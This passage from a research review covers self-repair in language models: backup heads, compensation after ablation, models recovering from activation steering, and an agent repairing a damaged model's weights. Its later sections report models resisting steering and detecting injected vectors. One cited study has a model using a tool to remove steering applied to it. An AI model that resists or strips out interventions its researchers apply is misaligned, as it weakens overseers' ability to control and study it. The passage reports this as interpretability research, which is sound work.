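Of the 97 directions, 81 come after the core and can respond to it. The researchers found a slope reliably different from zero in 68 of these, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the models as a whole, because the researchers chose the directions for their vocabulary.

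They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then used it to predict the contribution at +½ and −½. The held-out R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than an average, was 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.80 for Gemma and 0.65 for Mistral. These fits used two "own" values for each direction, one for true statements and one for false. With a single value for both, Mistral's score dropped to −0.41, worse than predicting the average.

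The responses at the new doses were also easier to predict because those doses lie between the old ones. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments, which assumes no law, gave about a quarter of the line's squared error. The true responses are therefore slightly curved. The line summarises them well, but many other smooth curves would fit as well or better.

The weights partly predict which slopes will be large. For each direction, the researchers measured how closely the vector the core writes matches the vectors the direction uses to read from the residual stream. Closer matches tended to go with steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match does not predict the slope's sign, so it cannot show in advance whether a direction will compensate for damage or pass it on. The match also correlated about as strongly with the direction's contribution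 in the intact model as it did with the slope's steepness.

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the response depended on instruction tuning or on how they disturbed the core. Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed the same kind of response. In Gemma, 11 directions opposed the verdict in both versions, and all of them came to support it in both when the reversed signal was strong enough. The results for other disturbances were more mixed. The researchers trained a perturbation that acts on every layer, and tried it alone and together with the swap. Of the 31 directions compared, 15 came to support the verdict on both true and false statements under the swap, the perturbation and the two combined.

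### The name movers again

A law found on a task and components that the researchers chose themselves might hold only for those choices, so Ahmad and his co-authors repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and the two names swapped in the partner sentence. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to respond, and seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. The table leaves out head 11.10, whose response was curved because it depended on head 10.7.

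| Head | What it does on IOI | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Suppresses the right name | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup that mainly copies the wrong name | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup that copies both names | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Labelled a backup here, but not in 2022 | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup that copies both names | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup that copies the right name | −0.018 |
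| 10.6 | Backup that copies the right name | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 10.1 | Backup that copies the right name | −0.004 (not reliable) |

The law works worst for the heads that best fit the description "backup". The three heads in the table that copy mainly the right name but aren't name movers have the smallest slopes, two of them indistinguishable from zero. Name mover 10.0, supposedly one of the heads that backups stand in for, responds more strongly than most of the backups.

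The count of seven depends partly on how the researchers measured each head's contribution. They got seven by taking each head's replacement from the intact model. When they took it from the disturbed model, as they did in the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted the half doses less well.

Gong and colleagues also found that the backup heads responded gradually. As the researchers reduced the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time, the length of the backups' outputs grew almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and finally 15.0%. The backups' contribution to the margin roughly tripled over the same range, so most of that gain must have come from a change in what the heads wrote rather than from the small increase in length.

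The two studies describe this response in nearly opposite terms. Gong and colleagues call the backup heads dormant, although in their own measurements the eight heads already contribute before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say that the compensating directions were already opposing the core. That fits head 10.7, but the eight backups together support the right name in the intact model, as the name movers do.

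They also disagree about head 10.6. Gong and his co-authors chose it as their example of a backup, and its direct effect tripled when they ablated the name movers, but its slope in the other study is close to zero. One possible reason is that the two interventions remove different things. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers supply, but at every dose their output still contains something typical of a name mover. Zeroing the name movers removes that too. If head 10.6 responds to a part of their output that is the same for both names, only zeroing would reveal it. The "name needed" signal that Rushing and Nanda proposed would be such a part, and it would fit the weak response of most backup heads to the "Mary" part.

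This possibility also limits the claim that every ablation is a dose. The claim holds for a neuron, because its activation is one number and any replacement is a point on the dose axis. But a head's output is a vector, so replacing it with zeros may not give a point on the line between its outputs for two names.

### Two estimates for normalisation

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restored to the logit about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues report that, in the responses they checked, normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in a single later neuron's contribution. The two figures don't contradict each other because they are percentages of different things.

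If normalisation multiplies everything by g, a neuron's contribution E becomes gE, a change of (g − 1)E. The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen that contributed −2.86 on true statements. At a dose of −7, g was 0.89, so rescaling accounts for (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86) = 0.31 of the measured change of 6.94. At a dose of −1, rescaling's share was never above 0.6%.

A high share of one quantity can occur with a low share of the other. In the earlier example of a logit of 15, a 2% rescaling restored 58% of the loss, but it would change the contribution of a neuron at −1.0 by only 0.02. The rescaling slightly changes every remaining contribution, so a single neuron accounts for very little of the restored amount.

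The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas swapping a signal for its opposite removes nothing, and a large dose can lengthen the stream. In Ahmad and his co-authors' measurements, g ranged from 0.89 to 1.16, so rescaling sometimes weakened the later neurons. They accept that their estimate does not apply to deletion. It also rests on one neuron in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model.

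Their better argument is that normalisation multiplies by a positive number, so it could not have changed the contribution of L38.n7088 from −1.42 to +0.47.

### Is it only a semblance?

The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "the semblance of self-repair", and its conclusion describes the effect as "the passive release of a pre-existing coupling". The measurements support "pre-existing" well, because in the directions studied the response begins with the first small reduction of the core's signal, with no sign of a threshold. It is harder to establish whether the response is also passive, or merely looks like repair.

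A counterweight is defined by its slope alone, so the term covers both heads that stop subtracting and heads that start adding support. In the earlier made-up comparison, ablating a name mover took a negative head from −1.4 to 0 and a backup head from 0 to +1.4. Both heads have a slope of −1.4, but the negative head's "own" value is 0 and the backup head's is +1.4.

The four larger models contain examples of both. L38.n7088 is close to the first kind, since it still opposes the verdict at the neutral dose. One direction in head 20 of Mistral's layer 22 is an example of the second, with an "own" value of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08. According to its line, it contributes +0.22 in the intact model and +0.39 when the core is reversed. It supports the right verdict throughout, and more strongly as the core gets worse. "Release" is a poor description of this change because the direction was not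 opposing the verdict in the intact model.

In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, however, the fitted lines suggest that every counterweight that opposed the verdict in the intact model would still oppose it at the neutral dose. In Llama, some switch to supporting the verdict before that dose, but their slopes are tiny. Released opposition therefore seems to explain the largest responses in this task, though not all counterweights.

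A straight-line response is not necessarily passive, either. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating fully on or off, but some heating systems supply heat in proportion to how far the room is below the chosen temperature. Their response is also a straight line, and they are already running before someone opens a window and cools the room.

The case against a switch also has gaps. Each point on a line is an average over hundreds of pairs, so the line would look smooth even if a direction switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Between doses of −1 and +1, the core's activation stays between two values that it takes on real statements, so a component that responded only to a missing or impossible signal would not respond in this range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on after an ablation.

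The main results also come from a single task, measured only at the token that follows "Answer:". They show how later layers respond while the model computes that token, but not whether the model would correct the effects of a disturbance as it continued writing.

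## Models that correct a disturbance in what they write

All the compensation described so far takes place while a model computes a single token. But each token a model writes becomes part of its input for later tokens, so if a disturbance makes it write something wrong, it can respond to the mistake many tokens later.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe a model that sometimes corrects a disturbance in what it writes. Unlike ablation, steering adds a vector to the residual stream to push the output towards some topic or behaviour. The researchers call it endogenous steering resistance when a model recovers from irrelevant steering while the steering is still active.

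### Pushed off topic

The researchers asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. As each model answered, they pushed it towards an unrelated topic by adding a vector to its internal state. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks that state down into thousands of features, each with its own direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, they added the vector at layer 33 of 80 for every token the model generated.

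A weak push had hardly any effect and a strong one produced gibberish, so the researchers adjusted the strength for each feature until first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the attempts and counted a new one only if the answer explicitly started again.

In one trial, Llama was asked how to calculate a probability while being pushed towards "body positions". It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

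Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. The new attempt was better about half the time, or in 3.8% of all steered responses. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved this way in under 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering must have caused the restarts. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar success rate (3.6% of 278 responses), which means the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

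The 3.8% probably understates how often the model recovers once steering has derailed it, because it is a share of all steered responses, including those that steering failed to derail. It also leaves out any recovery that the model doesn't mention. Models can cope with bad text without mentioning it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) found that they often answer correctly when words in the prompt are missing or misspelt. The comparison between models is less reliable. The researchers steered them at different relative depths, and chose layer 33 for the largest model partly because the effect was easier to see there.

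### What sets off a restart

Llama might restart because something inside it detects the steering vector, or because it reads its own off-topic text. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues switched the steering off and gave Llama the first 500 to 2,000 characters of its steered, off-topic answers as the start of its answer.

The undisturbed model started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of its new attempts were better. On the same questions with steering on, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its new attempts were better. Off-topic text is therefore enough to set off a restart, and the vector makes both restarting and recovering less likely. The restarts don't require any internal sensitivity to the vector, though these results don't rule it out.

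Models also sometimes correct errors planted in their reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step in a model's written reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of these continuations, without further prompting.

Some internal features contribute to the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues picked out 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with its own question or a different one. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they zeroed random features with similar activity instead, the restart rate was 7.9%.

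The researchers' original name for the 26 features, off-topic detectors, doesn't fit all of them. About half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones, and some were less active. When the researchers zeroed all 26 on 20 new questions, the success rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only three responses out of about 240 in each condition.

A sentence in the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, restarts rose to 31.7% and successful ones to 14.8%. The share of restarts that succeeded stayed close to half, so the instruction made the model try more often without making it better at recovering.

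### Staying on topic afterwards

A model that has just written a few relevant sentences is likely to continue in the same vein, and this alone might explain why Llama stays on topic after a restart. The researchers tested the idea on 447 successful recoveries. They scored the relevance of steered text in three conditions, on a different scale from the earlier scores:

| Text before the steered continuation | Average score |
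|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

Ordinary on-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the recovery. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger reminder of the question than ordinary on-topic text, or from an internal process that counteracts the vector.

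Selection could also explain part of the difference. The researchers chose the 447 cases because the recovery had succeeded, but they did not choose the continuations from ordinary text by whether they succeeded. The third score seems to come from the original recoveries, and if so, this selection alone would make it somewhat higher.

### Restarting and detecting without recovering

McKenzie and colleagues also tried to teach the behaviour to Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on invented responses in which a model goes off topic, admits the mistake and then answers properly. The training covered only the part from the admission onwards, so that the model would not learn to go off topic.

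The model restarted more often under steering when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The model may have learned to write the words of a correction without learning to fix its answer. Or the steering, which continues during the second attempt, may limit how good that attempt can be. This would fit the larger model's success rate of 95% without steering and 50% with it. None of the training took place under steering, so a different procedure might work better.

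A model can reliably detect an injected vector and still fail to resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had injected a vector and what concept it stood for. The best one detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often than before the fine-tuning, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the increase arose because the original models often produced gibberish when steered strongly, which didn't count as the intended answer.

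A model can also remove the disturbance if it has a tool for doing so. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B had a tool that removed steering, and used it on about 35% of turns when steered strongly towards negative valence, compared with about 7% when steered with random vectors.

### Repairing a damaged copy

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues reported a much more deliberate kind of repair in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They damaged a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers, by overwriting eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the matrix's normal spread. Noise with 60 times the spread had barely affected the model, but this copy solved none of the 64 maths problems in its initial test.

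The undamaged model then had to repair the copy. Its instructions were to find and fix some corrupted values, but they didn't include where the values were or how they had been corrupted. It could run Python code on the copy's weights and request up to 20 test runs. It could not train the copy or use its tools to access the original weights.

The model first looked at the copy's internal states, guessed that the fault lay in the earliest layers and tried some edits there, which didn't help. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in each output matrix it examined. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others.

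Having found the fault, it still needed a way to fix it. It tried limiting large weights to five times the median, saw more answers run out of tokens and dropped the edit. A limit of fifteen times the median worked better. It added another change, found that this made things worse and removed it again. It also applied the limit to 19 undamaged matrices, because it had concluded that the damage was widespread. Fan and colleagues later tested the parts of the repair separately on 200 new problems:

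| Version of the 27B model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |
| Damaged, with the full repair | 33.0% |
| Damaged, with only the faulty matrix edited | 55.0% |
| Damaged, with only the other 19 matrices edited | 0.5% |

The model had found the right matrix, but its error about the other 19 prevented much of the possible recovery. The full repair still brought the copy back to 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text. The repair didn't restore the original weights. The damaged rows still contained noise, but the largest value had fallen from 10.1 to 0.108, close to the original maximum of 0.071.

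Models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters failed at the same task when given damaged copies of themselves. Nearly all of the 2B model's code crashed. The 4B model misidentified the damaged layer and submitted an edit that had solved nothing in its own tests. The 9B model's code printed a spread for the damaged matrix about eight times that of any other, but the model never mentioned it. Each size had only one repair session, so the results don't show how reliably the 27B model would succeed or the smaller ones would fail.

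Fan and colleagues compare the result to an injured animal recovering, but the comparison is misleading because an intact model did all the reasoning and the damaged copy only supplied test results. The experiment doesn't show that the damaged copy could have repaired itself.

### How much the model's choices contribute

A fault that stands out so clearly might not need a language model to fix it. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted similar noise in vision models, and a simple script that zeroes unusually large rows recovered 94% to 100% of the lost performance. They note that the models are too different for this result to show that a script would have matched Qwen's repair.

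*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with a scripted search at repairing small language models. For one fault that affected both attention and MLP weights, the two chose from the same set of numerical edits, and both raised average accuracy from 24.89% to 71.25%. The recovery in that test came from the available edits, regardless of which one chose them.

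The choice matters more when nobody knows what kind of fault to expect. Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of vision models with five types of fault that it had not seen before. It repaired all 15 models, while a script written for the earlier faults repaired 4. Across the whole study, the agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where it diagnosed the fault correctly, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong. It also left all 21 undamaged models alone, so it wasn't simply editing every model it was asked to check.

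### The task, the error and the correction

In both Llama's restarts and Qwen's repair, the task stays in the model's input throughout. Llama's task is the user's question, which remains there however far the answer drifts. Llama corrected itself without being instructed to in the basic experiment, and did so far more often when the prompt included an instruction. Qwen's aim came entirely from its instructions, which were to find the damage and repair it. Earlier experiments found compensation within a single forward pass that needed no such statement of what to preserve.

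The model can also compare the error with the task, since both are in its context. Llama's context contains a question about probability and an answer about body positions, and Qwen's contains a test score of zero. A backup head, by contrast, responds to a change in what the name movers wrote, and no experiment has shown that it compares the result with the right answer.

The evidence for a chosen correction is strongest for Qwen, which tried several edits, compared their results and undid those that made things worse. Llama makes a simpler choice between continuing and starting again, and it usually continues. An attention head runs only once for each token, so it cannot try a second output based on the effect of the first.

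Every token of Llama's restart and Qwen's code still comes from an ordinary forward pass with fixed weights. But each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can respond to a mistake after making it.

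## Why training might produce compensation

Llama's restarts and Qwen's repair resemble what happens in ordinary use, where answers drift off topic and code has bugs. Compensation within a single forward pass is harder to explain, because nobody removes attention heads from a model in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect surprising because it "appears to be a waste of parameters", protecting the model against damage that never occurs after training.

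Compensation is hardest to explain when the backup is a true spare, a component that does nothing until another one fails. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the prediction error. In the example used in Gong and colleagues' proof, a small change in a fully dormant backup has no effect while the primary components work. Training on an intact network could therefore neither build such a backup nor maintain it. Either components sometimes fail during training, or the backups have some other use.

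Wang and colleagues hint in a footnote that backup heads may have another use. They think training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, but parts that behave differently over the full range of text may look redundant on a narrow task. For example, two heads that copy names in different contexts could both copy them in IOI sentences. This fits the later finding that the backup heads also move names in other text.

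### Dropout

Wang and his co-authors proposed dropout as the explanation in their main text. One common form sets randomly chosen attention weights to zero at each training step. If each weight has a 10% chance of removal, at least one of the three name movers loses its connection to "Mary" in 27% of passes, and all three lose it in one pass in a thousand. A network that relied on a single head would often make mistakes with dropout, so training would favour spreading the task over several heads.

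The Chinchilla model shows the Hydra effect even though it was trained without any form of dropout, including the kind that skips whole layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes self-repair. Their result does show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, and Rushing and Nanda's work supports this, since they found self-repair in several Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout. But dropout may still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small.

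It is harder to say how much dropout adds to self-repair in models trained with it. *Copy Suppression* reports weaker suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2, which we would expect if dropout contributed. But GPT-2 also uses a single matrix to represent input tokens and compute logits, while Pythia uses separate ones. With a shared matrix, each token's own vector raises that token's logit, which biases the model towards repeating the current token. Negative heads might have formed partly to suppress this bias, and the strongest ones the researchers found were all in models with a shared matrix. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would involve training otherwise identical models at several dropout rates and measuring self-repair in each.

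### Components that fail during training

McGrath and colleagues suggest that weight updates during training may occasionally break a component. A network in which other layers covered the loss would make fewer errors while it was broken, so compensation would be useful during training even if it had no use afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. They also mention a rival explanation, superposition, which is the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so that features overlap.

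Some components lose their functions during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, head 5.9 lost its ability to continue sequences such as the days of the week, just as head 11.0 became better at it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may have helped keep it stable, but they did not test this.

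Their data could not easily show whether other heads compensated as soon as head 4.6 failed, as natural dropout requires, or learned the task over several hundred updates, because the saved copies of the model are 1,000 updates (about 2 billion tokens) apart. One way to find out would be to ablate head 4.6 in the last copy saved before it stopped moving names. If the heads that later took over already responded to the ablation, they were backups before they were needed.

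Tigges and colleagues found that the circuits of larger Pythia models kept more of the same components during training, so larger models may suffer less natural damage. If natural dropout produced self-repair, larger models should show less of it. The IOI results of Gupta and colleagues fit this prediction, since the 410M model made up for the whole loss while the 6.9B and 12B models made up for about a third. This support is weak because models of different sizes differ in many other ways, and Tigges and colleagues followed circuits only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

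Another experiment suggests that the training data also matter. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) compares models trained on data with a hierarchical hidden structure to models trained on data with a flat one. When the researchers ablated single heads, the Hydra effect appeared only in the models trained on hierarchical data. The effect size was 1.82, where 0.8 usually counts as large, and the Hydra effect emerged at about the same training step as induction heads. When they ablated whole layers, the difference was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

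Both groups of models learned by gradient descent, the usual method of updating weights. If gradient descent occasionally breaks components, such breakage is apparently not enough to produce the Hydra effect. But the flat data may have led to less breakage, or given the models less worth protecting.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the iterative inference hypothesis, an explanation that doesn't depend on failures during training. Researchers proposed the hypothesis in 2017 for older kinds of network. It holds that the residual stream contains a rough prediction that each layer improves. If an earlier head leaves a task undone, a later head can still do it.

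To see how this would produce self-repair, suppose the logit of the correct name needs to rise by 1.0 on some prompt, and three successive heads each supply 70% of whatever is still missing.

| | First head | Second head | Third head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| First head ablated | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| First and second heads ablated | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

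Ablating the first head removes 0.70 but lowers the total by only 0.06, so the later heads make up about 91% of the loss. All three heads follow the same rule, and the second and third look like backups only because they come later. They also respond gradually. If the first head supplied 0.35, the second would supply about 0.46, roughly halfway between its values in the first two rows. Ahmad and colleagues changed the name movers' signal in steps and found that most of the IOI heads they tested responded in a similarly gradual way.

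For this to work, later heads need a signal in the residual stream that indicates how much of the task remains. Rushing and Nanda looked for such a signal by recording a head's output, then running the model again with that output added to the residual stream the head reads from. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. They call heads like this self-repressing. In an ordinary pass, a head never receives its own output at the same position, but later heads with a similar task do receive it and may respond in the same way.

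This evidence is suggestive at best. Some heads were self-reinforcing, meaning their direct effect rose, and others showed a mixture of increases and decreases. Adding a vector can also enlarge the residual stream. Normalisation would then shrink everything else the head reads, which could weaken the head's effect even if its output contained no signal that the task was done.

The response of the backup heads in GPT-2 small is better evidence. Gong and co-authors found that removing other sets of heads, chosen to do similar damage, did not expose the same backups. We would expect this if the backups respond to one unfinished task rather than to damage in general, but backups that formed through dropout might be equally specific.

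Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. In their experience, later components do not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads, which copy information from each token to the next. They suggest that the model has dedicated heads for this basic work because every prompt needs it. Other tasks may be too complex for several layers to repeat. S-inhibition heads, for instance, depend on information that earlier heads have gathered.

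The observation about previous-token heads is anecdotal. The self-repair formula would be a poor way to check it because these heads have little direct effect to restore.

### Suppression that improves predictions

Suppression is easier to explain, because lowering a logit can improve an intact model's predictions. Training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Raising a word's probability from 99% to 99.9% reduces the penalty by only 0.009 if the word is right. If it is wrong, the probability of the true next word falls about tenfold, which adds 2.3 to the penalty. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average penalty only if the word is right more than 99.6% of the time.

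*Copy Suppression* found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small makes the model's predictions less certain and reduces its overconfidence, while most heads do the opposite. (The paper also states that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this measurement and is probably a slip.) A head that lowers overconfident predictions will lower them less when an ablation has already made them less confident. Self-repair is then a by-product of calibration, the matching of a model's confidence to how often it is right.

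The same paper offers a closely related theory, in which negative heads form to correct naive copying. Many words are more likely to reappear once a text has used them, so early heads may learn to copy them too readily. The researchers could not choose between the theories. Both can explain, for example, why head 10.7 mostly fails to suppress function words such as "of". The model tends to be less confident about these words, and it also has little reason to copy them, since seeing "of" once does not make it more likely later.

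They proposed checking whether negative heads form at the same time as copying heads, and later work provides some of that evidence. In the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues followed, name movers emerged after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, and copy-suppression heads emerged over the same period, though at varying speeds. The suppressors also help with IOI in these models. When they act, both names already have high logits, and the suppressors mainly lower the logit of the name that occurs twice, which is the wrong answer.

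Dahiya and Blondin studied a stage early in training when Pythia models do worse than chance because they favour the repeated name. The head that later suppresses this name had little effect when performance was lowest, and began to suppress it strongly around the time performance recovered. When they replaced the head's output with an average in the mature models, the logit difference fell from 3.79 to 1.13 in the 160M model and from 3.23 to 1.63 in the 1B model, although both still chose the right name well over half the time. Training could therefore strengthen this head even if no other component ever failed, because the head corrected errors that the intact model was making.

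This explanation covers heads that lower logits, but not the backup heads that add support for the right name. *Copy Suppression* warns that the reason a head forms may differ from the main way it helps the finished model. For instance, head 10.7 also suppresses words related to the one it attends to, and it may have learned to do so only after forming for another reason.

### What training would have selected

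Some philosophers hold that what a part is for depends on what it was selected for. On that view, whether compensation has a purpose depends on which explanation is right, even if they all predict the same self-repair score. If dropout or natural dropout is responsible, training favoured weights because they kept errors low when other components failed, so it selected for compensation itself. Self-repair should then increase with the amount of failure during training.

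If calibration is responsible, training selected suppression because it improved the intact model's predictions, and self-repair is a side effect. Self-repair is also a side effect in backup heads that training selected for their work on other text. In both cases, self-repair could appear in a network whose components had never failed. The evidence from training supports this explanation best, but only for suppression.

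Iterative inference is an intermediate explanation. In an intact model, an early head contributes more on some prompts than on others, and a later head that supplies whatever is missing lowers the error on prompts where the early head does little. Training would then have selected a form of compensation for ordinary variation between prompts rather than for ablation. The later head could respond to an ablated head in the same way, because an ablated head would resemble one that contributes little on a particular prompt.

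## Whether any of these cases is goal-directed

A full explanation of how training produces compensation would not settle whether the compensation has a goal, because philosophers disagree about what having a goal involves. Some look at how a system responds to disturbances, others look at its history or its usefulness, and a few doubt that there is an objective answer. On the loosest of these views, even a marble in a bowl has a goal, so a backup head would have one too.

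### Persistence, plasticity and the marble in the bowl

The behavioural approach grew out of work on self-correcting machines in the 1940s, and Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed versions of it over the following decades. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) sets out the two signs of a goal that they relied on. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it compensates, within limits, for disturbances that would otherwise take it off course. It is plastic if it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. A hunting falcon is plastic because it heads for its prey from anywhere in the field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey moves. The definitions don't mention minds or purposes, and Nagel hoped to show that talk of goals is a convenient way of describing ordinary mechanisms.

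The standard example of a goal-directed system is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in the direction that restores the level.

Self-repair shows both signs to some degree. GPT-2 small keeps most of its margin on IOI after losing the name movers, and several kinds of component contribute to the recovery. By this test, the backup heads and the kidneys differ mainly in how well they compensate.

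But a marble in a bowl passes the same test. It rolls back to the bottom after a push in any direction, and from any point on the side. Hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Nagel conceded that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is persistent and plastic, and that a term covering all of them would distinguish nothing. Tugby, however, suggests in *Teleology* that thermostats and perhaps even the Earth's water cycle are goal-directed.

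Normalisation is a worse candidate for goal-directedness than the marble. The marble always returns towards the bottom, but dividing by a smaller number can push a logit past its original value or, if the logit is negative, further away from it. Copy suppression is more like the marble, because it pushes a word's logit down less when the copying heads push it up less.

### Attempts to exclude the marble

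To rule out such cases, Nagel also required the variables governing a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. He didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau considers several readings, along with further conditions that a defender might try.

| Added condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum hanging from a rubber band depends on temperature as well as gravity |
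| There are at least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet has two |
| The restoring forces work together | The kidneys and muscles respond separately to the blood, so they would fail |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | They balance in any goal-directed system that works |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system's own structure creates | The marble's balance also depends on structure, since it ends if someone shatters the bowl |
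| The causal link between them is not simple and direct | A pendulum can have a link as complicated as anyone likes |

Bedau imagines a pendulum whose rubber band changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The extra machinery makes the pendulum harder to predict without giving it a goal.

His examples show that the intricacy of self-repair in language models does not prove that it has a goal. In the IOI circuit, a backup head can add support for the right name while head 10.7 suppresses it less, so the circuit has two restoring forces, as does the magnetic pendulum. The backup heads respond through a long chain of learned weights, but that indirectness does not make their response more purposeful.

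Bedau himself argues that a system of this kind has a goal only if its behaviour benefits something. Suppose an animal has a balance organ that works like a marble in a bowl, or people use a marble and bowl to check whether a surface is steady. The marble moves exactly as it would in any other bowl, but now its movement contributes to a goal. Only something with interests of its own can benefit. A plant benefits from water, but the vortex in a draining bath does not, even though it needs water to continue.

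On this view, whether compensation in a language model is goal-directed depends on the model's users. Compensation could be part of a goal-directed system made up of the model and its users when it preserves a correct answer, but not when it preserves a wrong one, even if the same head did both. In an ablation experiment, nobody needs the model's answer, and the compensation mostly hinders the researchers. The view may be right about goals in general, but it doesn't identify which components inside a network are goal-directed.

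### Correction by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed an earlier, narrower behavioural test in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the difference between a system's present state and its goal. A homing torpedo qualifies because signals from the target keep changing its course. A snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before new information about the frog could alter it. A clock also fails the test, because its movement, though orderly, has no final condition to reach.

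This test removes two common objections to finding goals in self-repair. The straight-line responses that Ahmad and colleagues found are compatible with a goal, because Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour as linear or non-linear separately from whether it is goal-directed. They also accept that a teleological system can be fully deterministic, so frozen weights don't rule out a goal. An occasional overshoot doesn't rule one out either, since they describe a light-seeking machine that turns too far, corrects too far the other way and misses its target.

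They separate active from passive behaviour by where the energy comes from. In passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone, the object supplies none of the energy. This test might exclude the marble, but it doesn't help with a neural network, because the computer powers every operation.

A single attention head resembles the snake, since it acts only once per token. The network as a whole has more opportunity to correct errors because, before the answer appears, later layers read what earlier layers wrote. In the toy model from the Hydra study, the function f = u − x would make such a correction, because its output is the difference between the value required for the answer (u) and what the earlier part supplied (x). The erasing function f = −x does not depend on u, so it opposes x whatever its value and cannot correct an error.

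The test is therefore whether a compensating component responds to anything that stands for the right answer, as well as to the upstream signal. Qwen had its test results as such a standard, and Llama had the user's question.

McShea and Babcock (2024) argue in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that goal-directed things are persistent and plastic because something larger surrounds and guides them wherever they go. A torpedo moves within the sound field of its target ship. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball away in a straight line, and can get back on course after a bump because the Milky Way is still overhead. On their view, the beetle's behavior can be explained by both its mechanisms and its goal, since its nervous system does the steering but depends on the sky for direction.

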